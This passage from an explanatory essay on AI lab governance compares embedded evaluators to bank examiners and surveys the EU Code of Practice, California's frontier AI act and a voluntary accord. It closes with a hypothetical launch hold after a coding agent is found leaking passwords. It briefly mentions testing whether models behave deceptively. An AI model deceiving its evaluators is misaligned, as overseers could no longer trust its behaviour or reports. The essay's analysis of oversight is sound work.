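Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the bank examiners whom regulators place permanently inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Such examiners may still become too deferential to the banks. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervision had failed. Staff told him that examiners had grown too deferential, even though the banks did not set their pay. METR also lacks the examiners' legal authority,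 since it is at Anthropic by invitation.

These evaluators can report their findings to the company and, within limits, to the public, but none of them can stop a launch. Zvi pointed out that OpenAI's four new assessments also don't cover whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, which is something an internal auditor would check. The closest is a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A second stage, planned for 2027, would include examining how test results affect decisions to release a model.

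Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits. AVERI and 47 co-authors have proposed four levels of assurance, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Agreed levels would make it harder for a company to use the same name for a six-week review and a permanent team of six.

### What do laws and voluntary codes require?

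The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to prescribing a reporting line. Developers that sign it agree to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four parts: overseeing the work, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring those who manage them, and assuring the board that it all works. This division clearly resembles the three lines model.

The Code gives developers some freedom in how they assign these responsibilities, but it describes one arrangement that counts as sufficient. A board committee or another independent body oversees how the risks are managed, and the heads of research and product can manage them. At least one other executive, who must not also be responsible for research or product development, supports and monitors those heads. Someone such as a head of internal audit provides assurance.

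Mark Chen, who runs research at OpenAI, could not be the monitoring executive under that arrangement. OpenAI can keep its safety teams under him if it gives the monitoring job to someone else or shows that another arrangement meets the commitment. So the Code discourages labs from relying on a research executive to check research, but it doesn't forbid safety teams from reporting to one.

Developers that sign the Code also agree to provide enough staff, money, information and computing power for this work, and to use independent outside evaluators in most cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary Code in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Act binds all of them in Europe, but a company that hasn't signed the Code can try to show compliance in another way.

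California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, binding since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and describe their internal governance and use of outside assessors. They must also give staff who work on such risks an anonymous way to report a serious danger, and share those reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. The act does not specify who should manage a tester, but it gives her a route to the board, which may be too slow if a launch is ten days away.

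On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could have all three and still let the head of product decide its testers' pay. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents its new assessments as part of keeping its promise under the accord.

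### The flaw found ten days before launch

A lab could combine several of these arrangements for the coding agent. It could embed the tester in the agent's product team from the first week and have the head of safety set her pay. She can then catch some flaws at the design stage, but others appear only in a nearly finished model, so suppose she still finds this one ten days before launch.

An executive at the lab who isn't responsible for the launch date has already set a written limit of one leak in 1,000 trials. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended the same separation from schedule for whoever sets NASA's technical standards. A rate of 3 in 100 is above the limit, so nobody has to argue about whether it is serious.

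The tester orders a two-day hold and sends her finding to the product manager, the lead researcher, the security team and the risk officer. They all check it at the same time during the hold, instead of one after another as in the earlier charts.

| Days before launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 | The tester reports the flaw and orders the hold |
| 8 | The others have repeated her trials; the risk officer confirms the hold; engineers start on the filter |
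| 3 | The filter is ready, and the tester starts testing it |
| 2 | The risk officer lifts the hold if the filter has passed |

The filter passes if it gets through 3,000 trials without a leak. If it still leaked once in 1,000 trials, it would pass only about 5 per cent of the time. A filter that stopped 95 per cent of the leaks would still leave 1.5 in 1,000 trials and pass only about 1 per cent of the time. At two minutes each, the trials take 100 hours on one machine or ten hours on ten. The tester can start them at once because she has her own computing budget.

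If the filter fails, the launch has to wait for retraining, which takes three weeks. If retraining began eight days before the launch date, it would end 13 days after it. The lead researcher may refuse to interrupt his next training run, and only the chief executive can overrule him. This arrangement doesn't remove that conflict, but the security of customers' passwords no longer depends on how quickly she settles it.

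The product manager can also ask the chief executive to lift the hold. She may agree, since she is responsible for the whole company and a rival may be about to launch. But she has to give her reasons in writing, and the board's safety committee gets a copy with the tester's finding attached. If she overrules three holds in a year, the directors will have all three explanations and can question her about them.
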